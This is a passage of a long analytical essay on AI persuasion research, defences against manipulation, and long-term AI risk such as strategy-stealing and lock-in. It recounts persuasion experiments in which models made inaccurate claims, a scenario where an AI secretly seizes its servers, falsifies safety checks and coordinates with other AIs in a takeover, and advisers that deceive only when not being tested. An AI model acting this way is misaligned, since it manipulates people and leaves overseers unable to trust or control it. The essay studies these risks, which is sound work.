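### Reasons to think minds can be defended

One hopeful argument is that honest reasoning favours the truth, because evidence for true beliefs keeps accumulating. If each new piece of evidence doubles the odds of a true claim against its false rival, someone who starts with even odds should favour the truth by about 1,000 to 1 after ten independent pieces. Anyone defending the false claim has to explain away more and more evidence.

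However, a manipulator can mislead people by selecting which true facts to present. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence, each of which changes the odds by a factor of two, with 60 supporting the truth and 40 the falsehood. Someone who sees all of them should favour the truth by about a million to 1. Someone who sees only the 40 and assumes there are no others will favour the falsehood by about a trillion to 1. A listener who knows that the speaker is selecting evidence can allow for this, and one with an independent source can find the other 60.

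Shared evidence doesn't always bring agreement either. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia examine how it can drive reasonable people apart when they start from different background assumptions. Suppose two people think a treatment is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an official says it is safe. One believes officials tell the truth 90% of the time, and now thinks the treatment is 90% likely to be safe. The other believes they tell the truth only 20% of the time, and now puts the chance at 20%. Both reasoned correctly from what they believed. The paper argues that persuasion works by bringing people's background assumptions together, and finds support for this in 3,051 online debates. If so, an attacker might do most harm by changing whom people trust, because people could then reason soundly and still reach false conclusions.

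This argument is harder to make about values than about facts. No experiment would show Maria that she should care less about her neighbour's claims, unless her view rests on a factual mistake.

Another argument for optimism is that societies respond to manipulation. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that the many people competing for power adapt to new tricks and push back, so nobody can take over a society in an instant, as a hacker can take over a computer. The essay's counterargument is that some historical figures did take over countries, so a superintelligent AI could pick several promising people and help them do the same.

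*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a smaller attack, in which an AI tries to convince a busy politician that a trusted adviser is secretly undermining them. Society's overall resistance to persuasion might not help the politician, who might never tell anyone about the accusation. The essay draws on role-playing exercises about advanced AI. Its author thinks most players underestimated how persuasive such systems would be. Because these are opinions about imaginary systems, experiments with existing ones provide better evidence about what AI can do now.

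Minds that run on computers, if they are possible, would have defences that brains lack. Engineers could keep several copies of a mind in different places and compare them. If each of three copies had an independent one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that at least two would be corrupted is about three in a million. But if all three copies hear the same persuasive argument, they will probably all accept it, and comparing them will reveal nothing. If the copies hear different things, they will come to differ even when none is corrupted, and the engineers will again have to decide which changes are legitimate.

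They could instead show a message to one copy and watch the effect before the others read it. This would catch an argument that led to obvious madness or violence. It would work less well against one that led to a calm change of opinion, because anyone judging the new opinion would have to hear the reasons for it. The test copy might also be a person with a claim not to be used this way.

Attackers could benefit from copies too. Someone who stole a copy of Maria's mind could try a million versions of a conversation on it and use the most successful one on her. If each version had an independent one in a million chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. Digital minds would need to guard their copies at least as carefully as people now guard their passwords.

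### The assumption in Millidge's space war

Millidge sets this problem aside when he argues that defence wins between galaxies. He assumes that each side is a fairly unified AI civilisation, with error correction everywhere to keep its parts' beliefs and goals from diverging. In effect, he assumes that the defenders have already solved the problem of manipulation or have given up most of their freedom to change their minds.

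The assumption matters because his physical defences don't work against messages. Scattering the habitats protects them from a laser, but not from a message, which needs very little energy and which the sender wants to reach as many places as possible. If an attacker in Andromeda spread the output of one Sun-like star evenly over the disc of the Milky Way, each square metre would receive about 2,700 infrared photons per second. That is about 10,000 times as much light as the star would normally send there, and a modest telescope could read a signal in it.

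Distance does protect the defenders in another way, because the attacker's knowledge of its audience would be 5 million years out of date by the time an argument arrived. The attacker could send the design for an AI that would adapt to its listeners, but somebody at the receiving end would have to build and run it. A civilisation could also refuse to read anything from Andromeda without giving up much, whereas Paul would have to give up his friends to protect himself this way.

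Messages within the Milky Way are more dangerous. The defender's habitats have to share warnings about incoming projectiles, so they can't ignore one another. Signals take so long to cross the galaxy that a harmful idea could spread for a very long time before any correction caught up with it. Strict error correction could prevent this by holding every habitat to its original values, but it would also preserve any moral mistakes the founders made.

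## What persuasion experiments show, and whether minds can be protected

Christiano's two arguments about persuasion depend on how much a skilled speaker can change a listener's opinions. Nobody can measure this for a technologically mature speaker, but researchers have run large experiments in which large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, try to change people's opinions in conversation.

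### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across versions of the experiment.

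OpenAI's GPT-4o model was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each listener added only about 0.4 points to the shift in opinion, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

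The researchers also built a crude version of the attacker Christiano imagined, who always picks the natural remark that helps most. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the researchers sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

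The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded, but the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For a 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining every technique they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

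Lying did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims.

Lin and colleagues published a study of elections in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats with an AI moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. This happened even in the US before the 2024 presidential election, when most voters had already heard a great deal about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the paper, warn that such systems can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when explicitly told to be truthful, according to Nature Asia. Participants knew that the AI would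 try to persuade them, so the effect on a real campaign is uncertain.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

These experiments did not show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

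| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people tested in the debates and public contests had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

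Speed explains much of the gap. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

To test behaviour, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI.

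Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants who had discussed a political issue, typically ten months earlier. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, no effect on a new donation was detectable either.

The AI was clearly better than expert persuaders, but at a fairly narrow task. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. Friends, doctors or politicians whom people already trust might do better than the debaters, and human persuaders might also do better face to face.

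### Persuading people of the truth

An AI that can talk people into false beliefs might also be able to correct them. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Believers in a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence that addressed those reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

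*Science* later published a warning about the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the paper and its published analysis applied different rules for screening participants, and that a programming error had added spurious rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers and again show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

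Follow-up experiments suggest that evidence is the main cause of the effect. *Just the facts* reports that the effect persisted in most of eight variations of the conversation, tested on 1,297 people. Research published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, applied the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories, where prejudice might make people less willing to listen to evidence.

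Conspiracy theories about new events are harder to counter because few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run soon after the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the 1,514 participants either talked to a chatbot about their theory, read a sheet of 15 facts, or discussed cats and dogs with an AI. The chatbot could counter theories that were only days old. One conversation may also have made people more resistant to theories about later events.

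Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both attack and defence by telling an AI to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. They concluded that people are not inherently better at resisting an AI that misleads them than one that informs them. But defence had some advantages. Arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. It also greatly improved the mock social media posts people wrote, whereas arguing for a theory had little effect on their posts. And a later correction could undo the harm from a misleading conversation.

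Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards work only if the attacker has to use a model that somebody else controls. An attacker with its own model could leave them out, and the small model in the 2025 experiments persuaded people effectively without needing a leading company's resources.

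An error can also be corrected only if someone notices it and knows the right answer. Investigators can eventually establish what happened at a shooting, but not whether Maria's new values are mistaken.

### The case against strong persuasion

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that even superhuman AI would be very persuasive (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025, *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*). He studies what he calls open vigilance, in which people compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and judge the reasons offered. Evolution should have favoured these habits, because listeners who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. When people are unsure, they tend to keep their existing belief. If this is right, a cleverer speaker gains little, because even an excellent argument fails when the listener rejects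 its premises or distrusts its source.

Other research gives sceptics some support. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked what large groups of Americans did online during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is better evidence about ordinary exposure to falsehoods than about an AI that answers each of a listener's objections.

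Findings also differ on how much conversation adds to persuasion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that written messages from a language model could change attitudes, even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring messages nor making them interactive was clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The 2025 *Science* experiments had a similar result for tailoring but found a large benefit from conversation, and that result deserves considerable weight because the experiments were much larger.

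The fading of opinion changes and the small gains from larger models also support the sceptics. If every tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points, adding another 16 points would take about ten billion times as much computing. A civilisation that used all the energy of a star like the Sun could probably do that much computing, but nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion.

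The usual reply is that past limits on persuasion are evidence only about human persuaders. Propagandists had to think at human speed, could give full attention to only a few people at once, and forgot much of what they heard. Human vigilance developed against persuaders with these limits. Scientific American reports David Rand's view that the recent results contradict the common belief that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics.

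The experiments with debaters also show a weakness in listeners' vigilance. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). But the test at human speed supports the sceptics, because the AI's advantage vanished when it could no longer provide so much information. That advantage apparently came from giving people more reasons in the same time, rather than from exploiting a hidden weakness in the human mind.

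### Why a mature adversary could be different

A change of 13 points in the average rating could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13% of people moved 100 points and the rest did not move. An attacker who needs to win over one person with access to a dangerous weapon cares about rare, extreme changes, which can be hard to detect in an average. If one person in 1,000 moved from 0 to 100, the average would rise by only 0.1 points, far less than the uncertainty in these experiments. At that rate, eight million people in a population of eight billion would be open to complete conversion.

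The experiments were also very short. An attacker could talk to someone for years, and the one who persuaded Maria talked to her for two. If each conversation left a permanent change of 1.9 points and the changes added up, 20 conversations would leave a change of 38 points. The total might be much smaller if the listener had already heard the best arguments or had stopped paying attention. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

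Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also different from changing what they fundamentally want. A person can come to support a new tax because they learn that it would help the poor, without caring any more about the poor than before. The donations come somewhat closer to testing motives, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is little evidence that someone would hand over a planet's defences. Researchers could not ethically test whether participants can be made to betray the people they love.

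These results might also exaggerate the danger. Participants heard only one side of the argument, had no AI adviser of their own and had little reason to check claims carefully. In a real contest, opponents would reply, and the target's friends might become suspicious. The experiments show that today's AI can persuade better than experts under certain conditions. They don't show an upper limit on what a mature adversary could do, but they also provide no evidence that it could control anyone's values.

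### Defences and how they could fail

The most ambitious defence is an AI adviser that reads messages before its user does, as Christiano proposed. It could check factual claims, which people in the experiments did badly. A rough calculation suggests that deleting inaccurate claims would reduce the effect of the most persuasive AI in the 2025 estimates from about 16 points to 14. That AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, and each extra claim in the experiments was associated with 0.3 points of persuasion. But the attacker could replace the inaccurate claims with true ones chosen to support its case. To stop that, the adviser would have to decide which other facts the user ought to hear, which requires much more judgement than checking whether a statement is true.

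A warning system could also be trained on examples of manipulation. The model that predicted which reply would be most persuasive could help by flagging messages likely to change someone's mind. But it would also flag good arguments, because there is no agreed test for distinguishing them from manipulation. Examples collected for defence could also help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the 2026 experiments, does not share most of its transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train more persuasive systems.

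False alarms would be a problem even if everyone agreed what counted as manipulation. Suppose one message in 10,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of honest messages. About 99 in 100 warnings would be false. People would soon ignore the warnings, or would stop trusting honest strangers.

Warning people about a speaker can make them harder to persuade, which does harm if the speaker is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was instructed to argue for the view that academic economists agree on and not to deceive. Telling people that the model was politically biased made it less effective at correcting their misconceptions.

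Proof of origin, such as a digital signature that nobody else can produce, would let people check who sent a message. This would stop an AI from impersonating a friend or inventing supporters, but it would not protect against an honest friend who passed on a harmful idea. Knowing that a speaker is an AI may not help much either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested 955 people in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* and found that an AI's arguments still worked when people thought a human was making them. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots work even though people see them as AI, so the label may be a slight disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive.

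Restricting contact can reduce people's exposure to manipulation without anyone having to decide which messages are manipulative. The test at human speed is the best direct evidence for such a restriction. Limiting the AI to slower, shorter messages reduced its effect by about 4 points, or 30%, but it still changed opinions by nearly 10 points. A patient attacker could accept the limit and talk for longer. Stricter isolation would protect people better if they accepted it, but it would also cut them off from anyone who could tell them that their own leaders or advisers were wrong.

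Institutions can also require several people to agree before anyone does something dangerous. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of five officials, the chance of persuading them all is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that the attacker has an argument that would convince anyone, the risk stays at about 1%, and adding more officials doesn't reduce it. Officials with different backgrounds, different AI advisers and no shared source of information would be less likely to all be persuaded by the same argument.

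Requiring agreement can help an attacker who wants to prevent action. If ten officials must all approve the use of a shield, and the attacker has an independent 10% chance of turning each one against it, there is a 65% chance that at least one refuses. A civilisation could require wide agreement before using weapons but let a few officials start purely protective measures. This needs a clear distinction between weapons and protection, which was already hard to draw for active shields, and the attacker could try to persuade officials that an attack was defensive.

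### Checking the adviser

Most of these defences would depend on AI to read messages, check claims or watch for coordinated campaigns. An AI adviser that someone consults every day would have more chances to manipulate them than any stranger, and it could hide every outside warning from them. People could ask another AI to check the adviser, but they would then need to know whether to trust the checker, and the same question would arise for each checker they added. At some point they need evidence they can assess without relying on the systems under suspicion.

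Carl Shulman suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that such evidence could come from tests of AI systems and methods for examining how they work internally. He thinks these might become good enough to show which systems have superhuman judgement and consistently give trustworthy advice. Society could then settle many questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, or at least agree on best guesses. He thinks credible AI advisers could have helped the world avoid COVID-19. On this view, AI could make people harder to mislead than they have ever been.

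The natural way to start testing an adviser's reliability is with questions that have checkable answers. The adviser could make thousands of predictions about events that nobody involved can influence, and people could compare the predictions with what happened. People would need to agree on the tests before seeing the adviser's opinions on politics, because afterwards anyone who disliked those opinions would have a motive to call it unreliable.

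The number of tests limits how low a deception rate people can establish. If an adviser gives honest answers in 3,000 independent tests, people can be about 95% confident that it deceives them less than once in 1,000 similar cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a deception. This reasoning fails if a misaligned adviser can recognise a test, because it could behave perfectly until it had something important to gain. Shulman's proposal therefore also needs a way to examine the system internally, so that researchers can distinguish an honest system from one that is waiting for a chance to deceive them.

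Rival groups could also build advisers separately and compare their answers. A government and its opponents have different reasons to look for bias, so agreement between systems that each side had tested would be more convincing than either side's assurance. Agreement would mean much less if both had trained their systems on the same text or copied the same design. Disagreement would at least show people what to investigate, provided they could still follow the arguments well enough to do so.

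People need to establish trustworthy advisers before they face a very persuasive adversary, because someone who has already been manipulated may choose an adviser that approves of the manipulation. A mature civilisation would have had plenty of time to do this, and might keep detailed records of how its advisers were designed and tested. But if those advisers had been subtly wrong from the start, several generations might have grown up with their advice, and everyone able to judge the records would have learned how to do so from the advisers.

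Moral questions are the hardest part of the problem because nobody can check the answers against events. An adviser with a perfect record of predicting epidemics might still give bad advice about what people should value. Its designers could limit it to stating facts and explaining the best arguments on each side, leaving the final judgement to the user. But the user would then have no help against an attacker who argued only from true statements.

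## The view that the danger from AI ends with the transition

If people have to establish that their AI systems are trustworthy before relying on them, the years when they build the first powerful ones could matter more than all the years that follow. Some writers expect the danger from AI to be largely over if those years go well, because any later misaligned system would face aligned ones with far greater resources. On this view, AI would add to *q*, the one-off risk of the transition, but hardly to *r*, the risk per century afterwards.

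### Why the transition is the dangerous part

Carl Shulman thinks the danger will be greatest when AI takes over the work of improving AI. He told 80,000 Hours that having two years instead of two months for certain safety tasks in that period could make an enormous difference, because AI might hack the servers it runs on and undermine the safety measures.

In his interview with Patel, Shulman explained how people could lose control early without noticing. The software that trains an AI, the tools researchers use to look inside it and the checks on what it does online all run on computers. An AI that secretly took over those computers could disable or falsify all of these controls. Its overseers would keep receiving good reports and, believing that alignment was working, would build more chips, robots and weapons. They might not find out until their automated army ignored an order.

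In Shulman's scenario, developers could not rely on other AI systems to raise the alarm, because all the systems would prefer a takeover and act together. Misaligned systems might therefore make up nearly all the AI in the world during the transition, but they would make up almost none of it after a successful transition.

Rivalry adds to the danger. Shulman notes that a country one or two years ahead can delay building robot armies that might overthrow it, but may take the risk once others catch up. Like the production race that worried Gubrud, this pressure should weaken near technological maturity.

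### The strategy-stealing assumption

Having most of the resources helps only if their owners can use them about as well as the enemy uses its own. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds if, for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much influence, which they can decide how to use later. "Stealing" means copying. If a misaligned AI makes money by mining asteroids, an aligned AI can do the same and keep the proceeds for its users.

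Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each part as the AI uses its own. There would then be 100 equal competitors following the same strategy. Each could expect an equal share of influence, so people should keep about 99% of it.

Christiano took this argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' actions determine how they divide a fixed total. Taylor assumes that the game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. For any whole number *k* greater than 1, a coalition with at least

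(*k* − 1)/*k*

of the players can expect at least that fraction of the total, provided it knows its opponents' strategy. With *k* = 100, this gives the 99% in Christiano's example.

The guarantee holds whatever the unknown facts about the environment are, so the coalition doesn't have to predict which resources will be valuable. The coalition also doesn't need to keep its plans secret, which is useful because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

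Smaller majorities get a weaker guarantee. A coalition of 65% can fit only one full copy of its 35% opponent, so the theorem guarantees it only half the total. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition close to two-thirds can't get more than that. The shortfall is tiny for an overwhelming majority, and a coalition of 98.9% can still expect nearly 98.9% of the total.

Taylor was cautious about applying the theorem to the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. A plan for mining one asteroid may be useless to someone who owns another, so the majority would have to copy its opponent's method of turning circumstances into plans. Taylor says it is not obvious how.

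A majority may also get more than its share. In one of Taylor's examples, each player chooses from a list of options, and only those who make the most popular choice divide the total. A majority can secretly pick an option at random and have all its members choose it. If there are 1,000 options, an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly, so the majority can expect at least 99.9% of the total. Christiano argues, more practically, that a majority doesn't have to outcompete a minority because the majority can stop the minority from competing. People with 99% of the world's resources could seize a misaligned AI's factories and shut down its computers.

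Stopping the minority matters because the theorem concerns expected shares, and a high expected share can come with a risk of losing everything. For example, suppose 100 players each write down a number, and the player with the lowest number that nobody else chose takes everything. If 99 of the players are aligned and all 100 choose at random in the same way, the aligned players have an expected share of 99%, but the misaligned player has a 1% chance of taking everything. If such a contest happened every century, people would probably lose one within 100 centuries. A 99% share therefore gives lasting safety only if people can keep what they hold after losing a contest, or if they use their lead to prevent further contests.

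### How strategy-stealing could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and puts alignment first. People can copy a misaligned AI's strategy only if they have AI that is about as capable and does what they intend. Without such AI, they might own 99% of the world's computers but have nothing trustworthy to run on them. The hopeful argument about later centuries therefore depends on people having already solved alignment.

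A partial solution might give people AI that is safe but less effective, perhaps because someone has to approve its decisions. A one-off handicap would do little harm. If aligned systems lost a tenth of their resources once, people's share would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. A lasting difference in growth would be much worse. The power people use now would have to double about 44 times to match the output of the Sun. If the misaligned side went through 10% more doublings in the time those 44 took, people's advantage would shrink from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1. With 20% more, the misaligned side would end up with over four-fifths of everything.

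This calculation assumes that the majority does nothing to stop its rival. It also shows why maturity could make a lead permanent. Once both sides are using all the energy they can reach, the faster grower can grow no further, so people who still have a large majority by then could keep it.

Several other failures come from differences in what the two sides want or need. Human bodies are fragile, and someone might persuade people to change their goals. Christiano's other concerns include these:

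- People may fail to work together, while the copies of a misaligned AI act as one.
- A system that can threaten what people love, and has little that they can threaten in return, may get the better of them in negotiations.
- A system that cares less about a general catastrophe can take gambles that people would refuse.
- People spend resources on living well now, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything.

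Christiano suggests that spending on the present would give misaligned systems only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that even this could lose much of the universe's potential value, if people would later wish they had invested more. The size of the loss depends on how much people save. If people put half of their 99% towards long-term influence and the misaligned AI invests everything, they still account for 98% of total investment. If they put in only a twentieth, they account for 83%.

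Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to understand it, because designers would train their AI to imitate an even smarter system that had as much information about useful resources as any misaligned AI. This reply works only if the smarter system is also aligned.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he thought his list should also include the danger that people might know how to align AI but still give their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The share of resources under aligned control would then shrink without any attack.

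### Why a civilisation might become stable

A large lead gives little security if the next invention can overturn it. In 2023 Shulman offered a general reason to expect this kind of upheaval to end. Technology can't keep improving at its present pace because it will approach physical limits, and the changes it brings will then slow down. A society that keeps changing will also eventually enter a state it can't return from, if it can still reach one. So a society that lasts for a very long time must have stopped entering such states.

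Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a similar argument with a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always stops in one slot. Centuries of constant upheaval are therefore weak evidence that upheaval will continue. MacAskill adds that advanced AI would help leaders predict disasters and avoid mistakes, which have also brought down past regimes.

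Shulman's argument is about societies that last, and it does not show that ours will be one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, of which 900 face a constant 10% risk of destruction per century and 100 face a constant risk of only 0.001%. After 100 centuries, almost all of the safer group will still exist, and probably none of the others. The survivors would look very safe, but a civilisation chosen at random at the start would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long.

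The philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should aim for "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. In *The Precipice* (2020) he divides the task into getting through the present dangers and setting up lasting safeguards against new ones. Successfully aligned AI might help with both, but existential security also covers engineered diseases, nuclear war and every other existential risk. Thorstad disputes whether the risk can fall far enough.

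### How AI could make an order last

Safeguards that must last for thousands of centuries are hard to maintain because the people who run them die and their successors may want something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could solve this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can.

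In Forethought's account of the argument, one power dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. The power then either puts the AGI in charge or designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, the power can reload the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals, much as if American judges could ask the framers of the US Constitution what they had meant.

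Keeping the stored copies accurate would be the easy part, because engineers could compare them with one another, as they could with copies of digital minds. Suppose there are 21 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption every year, and engineers repair them annually. The chance that a majority would be corrupted in the same year at any point in a billion years is about one in 30 million. But the repairs would also preserve any flaw present from the start.

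Enforcement is harder to calculate because it depends on how the AGI behaves in situations that nobody foresaw. An original AGI reloaded after a million years would have to apply its constitution to people and machines unlike any it had encountered. The scheme also requires people to have solved alignment well enough to be sure that the AGI has the goal they gave it.

Lock-in could happen without a world government. A single country could use the same method at home, and two countries could agree to a treaty that binds the AI systems in both their armies and police forces. Each side would need to check the goals of the other's systems, which MacAskill thinks future methods for examining AI could make possible in principle.

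Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of the world locked in once uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has fallen sharply. This includes more than states that nobody can leave. If one of two rival countries came to dominate the world, for example, its government might keep changing for centuries, but many outcomes that had been likely under the other would no longer be likely. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for cases where events that could easily have gone differently affect the expected value of the future for a substantial part of civilisation's existence.

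His essay also explains how a government could reach lock-in before it had the technology to last indefinitely. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and each later period is twice as long as the one before but carries half the risk. Their chance of never losing power is then about 81%. Even if the risk stayed at 10% for every period, they would have a 12% chance of lasting through 20 periods, totalling more than ten million years.

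The evidence for all this is a chain of plausible mechanisms, because nobody has preserved a political order for even a small fraction of that time. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argued in a series of essays that this could be humanity's most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

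### A stable order can be a bad one

These mechanisms do not favour good institutions over bad ones. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime might never have ended. Its residual risk could have been extremely low, because its rulers would have had strong reasons to prevent pandemics, rebellions and rival AI systems.

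The people under such a regime might not object to it. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population designed to approve of him, without needing spies or prisons. The same technology could stop moral progress in a free society if each generation made sure the next agreed with it. People could also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could ensure that no evidence would ever weaken their faith.

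MacAskill thinks a global dictator would probably be worse than an average person in the same position, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator could later change course or give up power, but would never have to hear an opposing argument.

A world ruled by misaligned AI could be equally stable. MacAskill points out that AI which disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. That civilisation could copy its goals, correct errors and suppress rivals as effectively as a human-controlled one. It would fit Shulman's description of a lasting society, even though the transition would have been an existential catastrophe for humanity. A low risk of further upheaval therefore doesn't mean that the transition went well.

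Good physical defences could preserve an unjust order even without a dictator. If Millidge is right that a prepared defender can hold a distant star system against an equally strong attacker, whoever claims the stars first may keep them. MacAskill considers a "finders keepers" rule, which would favour the groups that were strongest when settlement began, and an auction, which would favour the richest. Even a carefully designed allocation system could rest on a mistaken principle. The choice could come soon after advanced AI is developed. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies they could reach.

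He estimates that uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgements about unprecedented events. If he is roughly right, people could align their AI and survive the transition but still lose much of the future's potential value.

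The founders could limit that loss by making only a few protections permanent, such as a ban on building AI that seeks power for itself, and leaving all other laws open to change. MacAskill warns that a commitment to minimal rules could gradually lead to a much more complete lock-in. Whoever controls the systems that enforce the ban could use them to enforce other rules. The founders could prevent this by making the enforcement systems impossible to alter, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the ban.

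## The view that AI stays dangerous after maturity

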